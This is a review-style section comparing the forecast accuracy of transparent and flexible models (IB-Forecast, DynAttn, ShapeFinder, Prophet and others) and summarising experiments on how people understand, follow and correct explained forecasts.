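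Even on new data, Shapley values measure how much an input influences the forecast, not whether it makes the forecast more accurate. A forecast that repeats current inflation had an RMSE of 0.809, lower than the forest's 0.917 with the same first figures, so some of the inputs that moved the forest's forecasts may have made them worse.

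## Forecast accuracy of transparent and flexible models

In the inflation study by Agyekum and Obese, repeating the current rate gave better forecasts than a random forest, and anyone can understand that rule without Shapley values. On other data, flexible models were much more accurate than simple rules. Much of the argument over transparent models is about which result is typical, since few forecasters would accept much larger errors for a readable model.

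### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, price and past sales. She argues that once analysts have prepared such data well, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. For example, the COMPAS risk score uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules predicts arrests equally well. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences.

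Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. Her team had repair tickets, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s, and records from a new manhole inspection programme. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and refitting them. The most accurate models they found were sparse. A readable model can therefore improve forecasts over the course of a project, a benefit that a benchmark on a fixed dataset can't measure.

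Her other argument is that if an explanation matched a black box everywhere, people could use the explanation to make their predictions and discard the black box. Any explanation of a model they still need must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where.

This argument holds for stand-in models, which Rudin calls explanations, but not for narrower statements. For example, "A 10% price rise lowers this forecast by 17%" can be exactly true of a neural network, although nobody could rebuild the network from it. Rudin would call such a statement a summary of predictions, a name she considers less misleading than "explanation".

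Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from classification, such as predicting whether someone will be arrested, whereas forecasters of hourly demand have to predict a quantity, often hundreds of steps ahead. Forecasters can also find faults without a transparent model. Hertel and colleagues, for example, used Shapley values to find out why one of Chronos-2's electricity forecasts was too low. Rudin accepts that some field might need a black box for high-stakes decisions, but says she has not yet come across such a field.

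### Explaining the best available forecaster

Kreuzer and colleagues instead keep the most accurate model and explain it afterwards. This can't make the forecasts worse, because the model stays the same. It also works when a company buys its forecasts from a supplier, or when a pretrained model forecasts sales for a new shop with too little history to fit a model of its own.

This defence assumes that someone has tried a well-built transparent model and found it less accurate. Otherwise, the company may be explaining a black box it doesn't need. The explanation can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*, Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025) explained an earlier version of Chronos using boosted trees trained to imitate its forecasts. The trees relied on running averages for power use and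 car-part sales, and Widener and colleagues concluded that Chronos falls back on simple statistics when patterns are complex. But the trees may just have failed to imitate the other things Chronos does.

### Building the selection into a flexible model

IB-Forecast and DynAttn are flexible models that select their inputs internally, using hard gates in IB-Forecast and continuous ones in DynAttn, so the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the forecast. Zheng and colleagues say IB-Forecast gives faithful explanations "at no accuracy cost", and Iacus and colleagues likewise present DynAttn as a way to reconcile complexity with interpretability.

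Gates show only which inputs a model lets in. Rudin makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier. In her example, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither map can explain why the classifier would choose one label or the other.

IB-Forecast partly avoids this problem. In its version for electricity transformers, the last stage is linear, so it forecasts each future deviation as a weighted sum of the deviations in the selected patches. A person could interpret those weights, but not the network that selects the patches. For the weather data, the last stage is also a neural network.

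### Errors on the IB-Forecast benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared forecasts for two electricity transformers in China and a weather station in Germany. ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly records of the two transformers, and ETTm1 and ETTm2 are records of the same transformers at 15-minute intervals. Each model used 96 time steps to forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over those four horizons, with each variable scaled to have a variance of 1 in the training data.

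| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQNet | 0.441 | 0.378 | 0.377 | 0.277 | 0.242 | 0.343 |
| IB-Forecast | 0.438 | 0.381 | 0.383 | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.344 |
| CycleNet | 0.457 | 0.388 | 0.379 | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.347 |
| PatchTST | 0.469 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.281 | 0.259 | 0.356 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.456 | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.297 | 0.253 | 0.358 |
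| DLinear | 0.456 | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.407 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.581 | 0.448 | 0.487 | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.420 |

Zheng and colleagues class TQNet, CycleNet and PatchTST as black boxes. IB-Forecast is about as accurate as TQNet, the best of the three. DLinear, a readable model that forecasts with a weighted sum of past values, has an average error 19% higher than TQNet's. That seems a substantial loss of accuracy, though the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which is far more flexible than DLinear, did even worse.

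About 80% of the gap between DLinear and TQNet comes from one electrical transformer, which supplied the data for ETTh2 and ETTm2. On the other transformer's hourly data, DLinear matched CycleNet and beat PatchTST. With only three sites in the benchmark, one unusual site can dominate the average.

DLinear may do badly there because it lacks a simple step. Suppose a linear model learns from a series that stays around 10, and its formula is

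forecast = 0.9 × recent average + 1

When the series is at a level of 10, the forecast is correctly 10. If the series later rises to 30, the forecast is only 28. A model that subtracts the window's average, forecasts the deviations and adds the average back would forecast 30, and a person could still read it. IB-Forecast includes this step, and Zheng and colleagues added it to the Temporal Fusion Transformer because models of that generation fit such data poorly without it. They took DLinear's errors from the paper that introduced TQNet, and the comparison doesn't include a version of DLinear with this step.

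IB-Forecast comes within 2.5% of the best black box on both ETTh2 and ETTm2, even though its last stage is linear on those datasets too. Its gates may account for some of this accuracy, but on ETTh1, removing them slightly lowered the error for the next 96 hours, from 0.388 to 0.382. The model without gates is transparent, because it combines a weighted sum of the whole window's deviations with a daily profile and the window's level and scale, all of which a person can read.

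CycleNet is another example of how much the comparison depends on which models are labelled transparent. It learns a repeating cycle and forecasts the remainder with either a linear map or a small neural network. With the linear map, it would be about as readable as DLinear. Its average error is only 1% above TQNet's, but Zheng and colleagues don't specify which version they list.

The gap between the models also changes with the forecast horizon, but not in a consistent direction. On ETTm2, DLinear's error is 12% higher than TQNet's for the next day and 40% higher for the next seven and a half days. On Weather, it is 25% higher for the next 16 hours, but the two errors are practically equal for the next five days, although DLinear's mean absolute error is still 11% higher at that horizon. A longer horizon can contain more patterns that only a flexible model captures, or it can be so hard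 to predict that all models do about equally badly.

### What selecting inputs costs

IB-Forecast loses some accuracy by leaving out most of its input. Zheng and colleagues retrained it with different limits on the share of the input it could use. With 13 to 20% of the input, its squared error was up to 3.5% higher and its absolute error up to about 6% higher than with all of it.

The benchmark may understate this loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues mention the 20% target only for their explanation studies, so the accuracy comparison may have used different models, with more gates open. On ETTh1, the error for the next 96 hours is slightly lower in the accuracy comparison (0.382) than for a model with 13.6% of its gates open (0.388).

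The loss of accuracy was much larger in the artificial data with planted drivers, where a short bump carries most of the useful information. PatchDecomp, which uses the whole window, had an error of about 0.16 there, compared with 0.30 for IB-Forecast. If the gates miss part of the bump, the rest of the window can't make up for it.

IB-Forecast also falls further behind on some datasets with many variables. Its average error is 2.4% above TQNet's for 321 electricity customers, 3.0% for 137 solar plants and 9.0% for 862 road-traffic sensors. Doubling the width or depth of the gate network made almost no difference. A more likely reason is that IB-Forecast handles each variable separately when there are this many, while TQNet combines them. Only a model that combines data from different sensors can use a jam at one to improve its forecast for the next.

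### DynAttn and the models that failed

Iacus and colleagues report much larger gains for DynAttn, which they compared with five other forecasters of conflict deaths from August 2024 to July 2025. DynENet is DynAttn's linear predecessor, Prophet is additive, and PatchTST and LSTM are neural networks. VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a public forecasting service that combines many machine-learning models. The table gives the RMSE in deaths per month at some of the horizons, with missing forecasts counted as zero.

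| Model | Countries, 1 month | Countries, 4 months | Countries, 7 months | Countries, 12 months | Cells, 7 months | Cells, 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynAttn | 105 | 218 | 404 | 278 | 50.11 | 7.25 |
| VIEWS | 282 | 288 | 531 | 505 | 50.05 | 7.24 |
| LSTM | 406 | 424 | 573 | 569 | 49.97 | 7.71 |
| Prophet | 239 | 354 | 901 | 305 | 51.31 | 14.40 |
| DynENet | 438 | 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁵³ | 8 × 10²⁷ | infinite | 4 × 10¹³² |
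| PatchTST | infinite | infinite | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | infinite | infinite |

DynENet's error of 6 × 10⁵³ deaths far exceeds the number of people who have ever lived. This can happen when a linear model forecasts the logarithm of deaths and the software converts an extreme value back to a count, although Iacus and colleagues don't explain the error. Capping each forecast at the country's highest recorded monthly toll would have prevented it. DynENet also produced forecasts for only 103 to 112 of the 191 countries. Because it broke down in this test, its results don't measure how accurate a working linear model would have been. PatchTST, a flexible model, failed just as badly.

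The comparison is still unfair when the missing forecasts are excluded, because the two models are then scored on different sets of countries. At three months, DynENet's RMSE was 104 for the 106 countries it covered, and DynAttn's was 175 for all 191. The countries DynENet left out could include some of the most violent ones, so a fair comparison would score both models on the same 106.

For countries, DynAttn also beat the three forecasters that did work, VIEWS, LSTM and Prophet. Its error was 9 to 68% lower than that of the best of the three, depending on the horizon. For grid cells, it had the lowest error at ten of the twelve horizons. LSTM and VIEWS were marginally better at seven months, and VIEWS was marginally better at eight.

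However, the score at each horizon appears to cover only one month, and a few wars account for most of the error. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths in the test year, or about 4,760 a month. A 30% error for Ukraine, with perfect forecasts for the other 190 countries, would give an RMSE of about 103, almost the same as DynAttn's overall RMSE at one month. DynAttn's RMSE was lower at 11 months (124) than at two months (140). Forecasts normally get worse further ahead, so the results probably depend more on what happened in particular months than on the horizon. A test over several years would show whether DynAttn's lead lasts.

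Even if DynENet had worked, comparing it with DynAttn wouldn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model, because the two models differ in more than flexibility. DynAttn uses a probability distribution designed for counts with many zeros, and its training gives extra weight to months with deaths. A linear model could do both. An analyst could isolate the value of flexibility by replacing DynAttn's attention encoder with a weighted sum, keeping everything else the same, and tuning both versions equally carefully. Iacus and colleagues say that DynENet may forecast better when histories are very short or relationships are purely linear.

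### Forecasting conflict from past cases

A model with far fewer inputs has beaten VIEWS in another test. Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, describes ShapeFinder, which uses only the location and timing of past deaths. For each zone with deaths in the previous 12 months, it

1. represents the deaths as a three-dimensional pattern of longitude, latitude and month, and rescales it to a standard size,
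2. searches records going back to 1989 for patterns with a similar shape and a similar number of violent cells and months,
3. looks up what followed each match and groups the similar outcomes, and
4. forecasts the average of the largest group.

The model compares the shapes of two patterns by finding the least movement of deaths that would turn one into the other, multiplying the share of deaths moved by the distance they move. For instance, moving half of the deaths by a fifth of the pattern's width gives a difference of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the model requires a difference below 0.15 for a match. If two of three matches have similar outcomes, the model forecasts the average of those two outcomes and gives that scenario a probability of two thirds.

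Schincariol tested the model on four half-year periods in 2022 and 2023. It had a lower squared error than VIEWS in over 62% of about 6,000 cases (a case is one cell in one period), though many of the improvements were small. The difference was larger for total deaths in 111 conflict zones, where the average log ratio of the errors was 0.708. If the logarithms are natural, VIEWS's error was typically about twice as large.

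The test favours ShapeFinder in some ways. VIEWS issued its forecasts live and is designed to forecast up to 36 months ahead, while Schincariol ran ShapeFinder afterwards and chose its settings for a six-month horizon. He acknowledges that VIEWS might do much better if its developers optimised it for that horizon. Most of ShapeFinder's advantage came from zones where VIEWS forecast too many deaths. When deaths in the half-year exceeded three times the previous year's total, both models forecast far too few. ShapeFinder also can't predict an outbreak outside zones that were already violent, and such outbreaks account for about 10% of deaths.

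ShapeFinder is transparent in a different sense from a linear model. Users can look up the past conflicts behind a forecast, but not the effect of drought or poverty, which the model doesn't include. Schincariol also concedes that people find three-dimensional shapes hard to judge. People could directly inspect the simpler patterns in an earlier version for whole countries, but in the new version only the link to past cases remains clear.

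Simple forecasts also did well in the VIEWS team's competition to predict changes in conflict deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that the best individual entries were complex models, but most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change. The winner's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how accurate another team's complex model will be.

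The usual error measures may partly explain this result. Suppose a place has a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month and a 99% chance of none. Always forecasting zero gives a mean squared error of 0.01 × 120² = 144. Forecasting the true average of 1.2 deaths gives 142.6. Knowing the exact risk therefore reduces the error by only 1%, although that knowledge could matter a great deal to an aid agency.

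For the next competition, Hegre and colleagues asked for the full range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Some entries are very easy to understand. One bases its forecast on the distribution of a country's recent monthly deaths, so a country with 50 deaths in one of the last ten months and none in the others gets roughly a 10% chance of 50 deaths. By design, this model can't predict a change in trend.

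### Features and tuning in business forecasts

Widener and colleagues compared four kinds of model on six share prices, one record of power use, 66 pedestrian counts and monthly sales of 2,674 car parts. One was ARIMA, a classical statistical model that forecasts from a weighted sum of recent values and forecast errors. The others were boosted trees, Chronos and the language model Llama, which they fine-tuned to continue a series of numbers.

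They divided each model's mean absolute error by the average error, in the training data, of repeating the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour on the previous day:

| Data | ARIMA | Boosted trees | Chronos | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 7.69 | 4.32 | 5.48 | 8.92 |
| Power use | 2.89 | 0.84 | 2.33 | 14.07 |
| Pedestrians | 1.86 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.77 |
| Car parts | 1.38 | 0.77 | infinite | infinite |

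The boosted trees were the most accurate on all four, and ARIMA's errors were 1.8 to 3.4 times as large. Widener and colleagues had given the trees calendar variables, seasonal waves, moving averages and lags chosen for each kind of data, while ARIMA used only the series itself. They call domain knowledge the most critical factor and cite earlier research in which such features made boosted trees more accurate. This supports Rudin's emphasis on meaningful features, although the most accurate model was still a flexible one that they had to explain with Shapley values. They did not test a linear model with the same features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the trees themselves contributed.

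The infinite scores for car parts may come from division by zero rather than from extremely bad forecasts. A part whose sales never changed during training has a seasonal error of zero, and dividing by that error gives infinity. This would affect every model equally, but ARIMA and the boosted trees have finite scores, so Widener and colleagues seem to have treated such parts differently for different models.

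The ranking for share prices depends on the measure. By average percentage error, Chronos (5.3%) and ARIMA (5.9%) beat the boosted trees (10.3%). Suppose two shares both cost $100, and one usually moves by $2 and the other by $10:

| Model | Error, calm share | Error, volatile share | Average relative to usual moves | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $20 | 1.5 | 11% |
| B | $6 | $10 | 2.0 | 8% |

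Model A is more accurate when errors are measured relative to the usual moves in the data, while model B is more accurate in percentage terms. Widener and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do well in stable, trend-driven settings such as finance, but only the percentage errors support this. The result may also be out of date, because they used an older version of Chronos. The newer Chronos-2 did not rank consistently either in supermarket tests by Hong and colleagues.

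A transparent model can also be clearly more accurate than a flexible one on one dataset and clearly less accurate on another. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (Shapiro and Panvelwala, 2026) compared Prophet with a random forest and several versions of ARIMA. On retail demand, Prophet's RMSE was 55% lower than the random forest's. On Tesla's share price, it was 31% higher than the random forest's and about 53% higher than ARIMA's.

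Prophet's structure suits the retail demand data but not the share price data. Retail demand has weekly and yearly cycles, which Prophet's seasonal terms can follow. For a share price, the latest value is usually the best starting point. ARIMA starts there, but Prophet starts from its fitted trend. If the share costs $250 and the trend line is at $230, Prophet's first forecast will be about $20 too low, apart from any seasonal adjustment.

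Shapiro and Panvelwala report that all these differences are statistically significant, but their printed code does not correct for correlation between errors on consecutive days. This can make a single long run of errors look like many independent ones. Their retail test also lacks a strong flexible competitor such as boosted trees, and its only seasonal ARIMA model has a weekly cycle but no yearly one.

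Tuning made a large difference to the accuracy of ARIMA models. On the retail data, the best version had an RMSE of 0.274 and the worst 0.350, which is 28% higher. Someone who compared a flexible model with only the worst version would have greatly overestimated how much flexibility improves accuracy.

### How much data an interaction needs

Flexible models have a real advantage when inputs interact, provided there is enough data to learn the interactions. Suppose every input is coded as +1 or −1, such as discount or no discount, with all combinations equally common. Sales depend on the inputs separately, plus one interaction of size c, plus noise with a variance of 1. An additive model misses the interaction, which adds c² to its mean squared error. A model that estimates k possible interactions can capture it, but the mistakes in those estimates add about k / n, where n is the number of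 independent observations. The more flexible model is better when

n > k / c²

If c is 0.2 and the analyst already suspects that discounts work differently in flu season, k is 1 and about 25 weeks of data are enough. The analyst can add this one term to a linear model and keep it readable. If the analyst has 20 inputs and doesn't know which ones interact, there are 190 possible pairs, and the model needs about 4,750 weeks, or 91 years, of data from one shop. A chain with 500 shops collects that much in ten weeks, if customers respond the same way in every shop and the shops' results are independent.

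Regularisation lowers these numbers, because a model that shrinks weak interactions towards zero estimates them with less error. Even so, DynAttn has very little data for learning interactions. A country's model has about 415 months of history before the test period, and its 123 inputs form 7,503 pairs. DynAttn's advantage may therefore come less from interactions than from its count distribution or the way it weights violent months, both of which a linear model could also use.

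## Experiments with people who use transparent or explained models

Most organisations let staff adjust the forecasts their software produces, as Feddersen (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*. The accuracy of the final forecast therefore depends on people as well as the model. Transparency might help staff understand the model better, follow it when it is right, catch its errors, and make better final forecasts.

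Achieving one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee the others. A planner at the tissue shop may work out that the model adds 20 boxes for a promotion and accept its forecast of 60, but not notice that a colleague entered the promotion in the wrong week. Researchers have tested all four outcomes, though often with house prices or fraud cases instead of time series.

### Understanding the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions. The groups with a model differed only in whether it used two or eight of the facts and whether the screen showed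 its coefficients.

Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model came closest. That model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, which people can work out roughly in their heads. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than people who saw none. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. So a linear model with only eight inputs can already be too long to help its readers. Eight is close to the limit of seven, give or take two, that Rudin cites.

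Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience about models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Some saw plots of an additive model, and others saw Shapley values for a boosted-tree model with about the same accuracy. The additive group answered more questions about the plots correctly, felt more confident in their understanding and found the task less demanding. However, only four questions, such as which input ranked third, had a right answer, and few people in either group could accurately describe what the plots showed.

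### Following the model's advice

In the apartment experiments, better understanding did not make people follow the model more closely. People's final estimates were about as far from the predictions of the readable two-input model as from those of the hidden eight-input model. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the readable model, but this difference disappeared in the repeat.

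In their third experiment, with 1,000 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for an estimate before and after each prediction and calculated the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who revises an estimate from $900,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. Again, the readable two-input model had no significant advantage over the hidden eight-input one. Labelling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either. But labels may matter when people see a forecast turn out wrong. McKinley, Brau and colleagues report that managers react more strongly to errors from AI forecasts than to errors from traditional models that perform equally well (*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, 2026).

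Transparency could also make people use a good model less. In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) gave laboratory participants identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and transparency. Feddersen cites their work when describing the risk that people distrust an algorithm once they see how simple it is. This risk would be especially high for sparse models.

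Post-hoc explanations can have the opposite effect. In a house-price experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people who saw Shapley values tended to stay closer to the AI's prediction, but not when they also saw an explanation that highlighted information that could complement their own judgement. Staying closer helps only if the AI's prediction is better than the person's own estimate.

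Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, tested written explanations of forecasts. They gave 116 business students 30 charts of what looked like share prices, each with a forecast for the next period, a 95% interval and an explanation. The explanations were short or long, and confident or tentative. Students changed 41 to 45% of the single-number forecasts whichever kind they received. Long, confident explanations led to smaller changes in the width of the intervals, averaging 14% compared with 16 to 17% for the other kinds. Because every student received explanations, the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none.

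The explanations also did not describe how the forecasts were made. The researchers generated the price series artificially and forecast them with exponential smoothing, which uses only past values. Yet one explanation attributed a price rise to a new government subsidy and said the price would now drop. The experiment therefore tested how persuasive a story is and did not test the effect of explaining the model accurately.

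In one class, 47 students also rated how helpful each explanation was:

| Rating of the explanation | Forecasts changed | Average percentage error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| No real value | 41.3% | 19.8% |
| Helpful | 26.9% | 16.0% |

Gönül and colleagues conclude that informative explanations persuade people to accept a forecast. But students may have rated an explanation as helpful because they already agreed with the forecast. They may also have found explanations less convincing for the more volatile series, which are harder to forecast, and this could account for the differences in error.

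### Catching errors

In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this coefficient had good reason to distrust the prediction, but they corrected it less than people who couldn't see the coefficients. The repeat experiment had the same result.

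The coefficients probably distracted people from the apartment itself. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, half saw a message warning them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, people who saw the coefficients again made smaller corrections. Participants who saw it made larger corrections, and transparency made no significant difference among them. Forecasting software could give a similar warning when a planner enters a price outside the range in the training data, and this would work for a flexible model too.

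The coefficients did help the researchers, who used them to find apartments that the model would get wrong. Transparency may therefore be more useful for finding a model's weak points than for estimating a dozen prices.

However, even experienced model builders can miss faults. Kaur and colleagues also watched 11 data scientists use either additive plots or Shapley values to look for six common problems in a model and its data. On average, they found 2.5 of the six. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which created a sudden peak in predicted income at that age. Only four participants questioned the peak. Another accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

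Two columns also contained the same information about education, like the tissue shop's two price columns. Only three of the 11 noticed that the importance could be split between the two education columns. Yet the average confidence in understanding the plots was 5.6 out of 7. Rudin's team, by contrast, found many errors by reading models of New York's electricity grid, but worked on those data for much longer than a single session.

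In the survey, some people saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw correct charts, and those with additive plots were more sceptical than those with Shapley values. But they rated the model about as ready for use as people with correct charts did, and were no more likely to voice suspicions about it.

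In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied written explanations of electricity forecasts, using two language models in place of human readers. The language models had to judge whether a forecast of a household's weekly use was wrong by less than 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, or more. They were right 42% of the time when given Shapley values and overall accuracy figures, and 39% when also given a written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Always answering "5 to 15%" would have been right for 29 of the 60 weeks, or 48%, so none of this information was much use for the task.

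In another test, the explanations appeared to make the language models less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal inputs. That would be a serious problem in an early-warning system, but language models may not respond to explanations as people do.

### Making better final forecasts

For ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. Showing the model's coefficients didn't improve the final estimates, and the group that saw all eight coefficients had the largest errors.

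Shapley values didn't clearly improve decisions in an experiment with fraud analysts either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professionals, on fraud and other risk data. Reviewers saw a model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. No version reliably increased the share of correct decisions, but several made reviewers more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by up to 58%.

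The accuracy estimates are imprecise, however. The most favourable version multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.19, with a standard error of 0.23. If reviewers are right 70% of the time without an explanation, the result is compatible with accuracy of about 65% to 80% with one. The study therefore can't rule out a useful improvement. It also found that explanations with better scores on automated measures, including deletion tests, did not seem clearer to reviewers or make them more confident.

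Results were better in a sales-forecasting experiment by Feddersen, who recruited 240 online workers with management or sales roles, or students aiming for them. They reviewed 14-day forecasts for three Walmart food products, made with the additive model Prophet. One group saw only the forecasts. A second also saw the parts that Prophet adds up. For Memorial Day 2016, for example, one product's forecast was

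72 (general level) − 28.4 (time of year) − 16.5 (Monday) + 43.1 (holiday) = 70.2

A third group could also redraw the parts. Seeing the parts led to fewer harmful changes and less variation between people, but being able to redraw them led to the most harmful changes overall. Participants were most satisfied with the version that showed only the forecast, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which display works best.

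These participants had little information that Prophet lacked, so leaving the forecast alone was usually their best option. But the bonus paid only for improvements on the model, which gave them a reason to change the forecast. The experiment shows that transparency can discourage bad changes, but it provides little evidence on whether transparency helps planners who have information the model lacks.

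In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions and information of their own. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's about the same weight each time. Suppose the algorithm predicts 100 sales for each of two products. For the first, a planner correctly expects 140 because of a festival that isn't in the algorithm's data. For the second, the planner guesses 120 for no good reason, and 100 is correct. Averaging gives 120 and 110, so the planner follows the algorithm too closely for the first product and not closely enough for the second.

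This habit raised prediction error by 20 to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced their error by 25%. A third experiment encouraged people to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, which reduced the error by 34%.

A list of inputs is much easier to provide than a transparent model or Shapley values. A list of open gates could serve the same purpose, but it could mislead. If the gate for promotions is closed because the model already detects promotions from the price, a planner who adds the effect of a promotion to the forecast will count it twice.

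Planners also need to have useful information and recognise it. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), a study of adjustments to forecasts, found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Their downward adjustments usually improved the forecasts, especially when large.

### An experiment on ablation importance and elasticities

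None of these experiments tested ablation importance or elasticities. The coefficients in the apartment experiments come closest, since they show how much the prediction changes when an input changes by a fixed amount.

A suitable experiment could use simulated sales like those of Hong and colleagues, where the researchers know the true effect of price. Demand planners would all receive the same forecasts from one additive model. Researchers would randomly assign them to see the forecasts alone, or with ablation scores, elasticities or the model's own curves, and would measure the four outcomes separately:

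1. **Understanding:** planners predict how the model's forecast would change if the price rose by 10%.
2. **Following:** planners give their own estimate before and after seeing a sound forecast, which gives the weight of advice.
3. **Catching errors:** some forecasts contain a planted fault, such as a price entered in cents instead of dollars, and researchers count both missed faults and false alarms.
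4. **Final forecasts:** researchers compare the planners' final errors with the model's own. Some planners also learn of a local event that the model doesn't include.

Planners should also predict how real sales would respond to the price rise. In the earlier confounded example, the model forecast a 21% fall when the real fall would be 17%. A planner who answers 21% to both questions has understood the model but overestimated the real fall. Half of the planners who see elasticities could also read a note explaining that these describe the model's behavior, not customers', to test whether the warning prevents this mistake.

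Testing whether people understand ablation scores requires a different question, such as whether the shop can stop paying for one of its two identical price feeds. Planners who think a high score means a feed is irreplaceable would keep both, although one is enough.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If half of the planners catch a fault without help and 60% catch it with elasticities, researchers would need about 385 planners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one faulty forecast per planner. Giving each planner several faulty forecasts would reduce that number, but planners might start to expect faults and check more carefully than they do at work.
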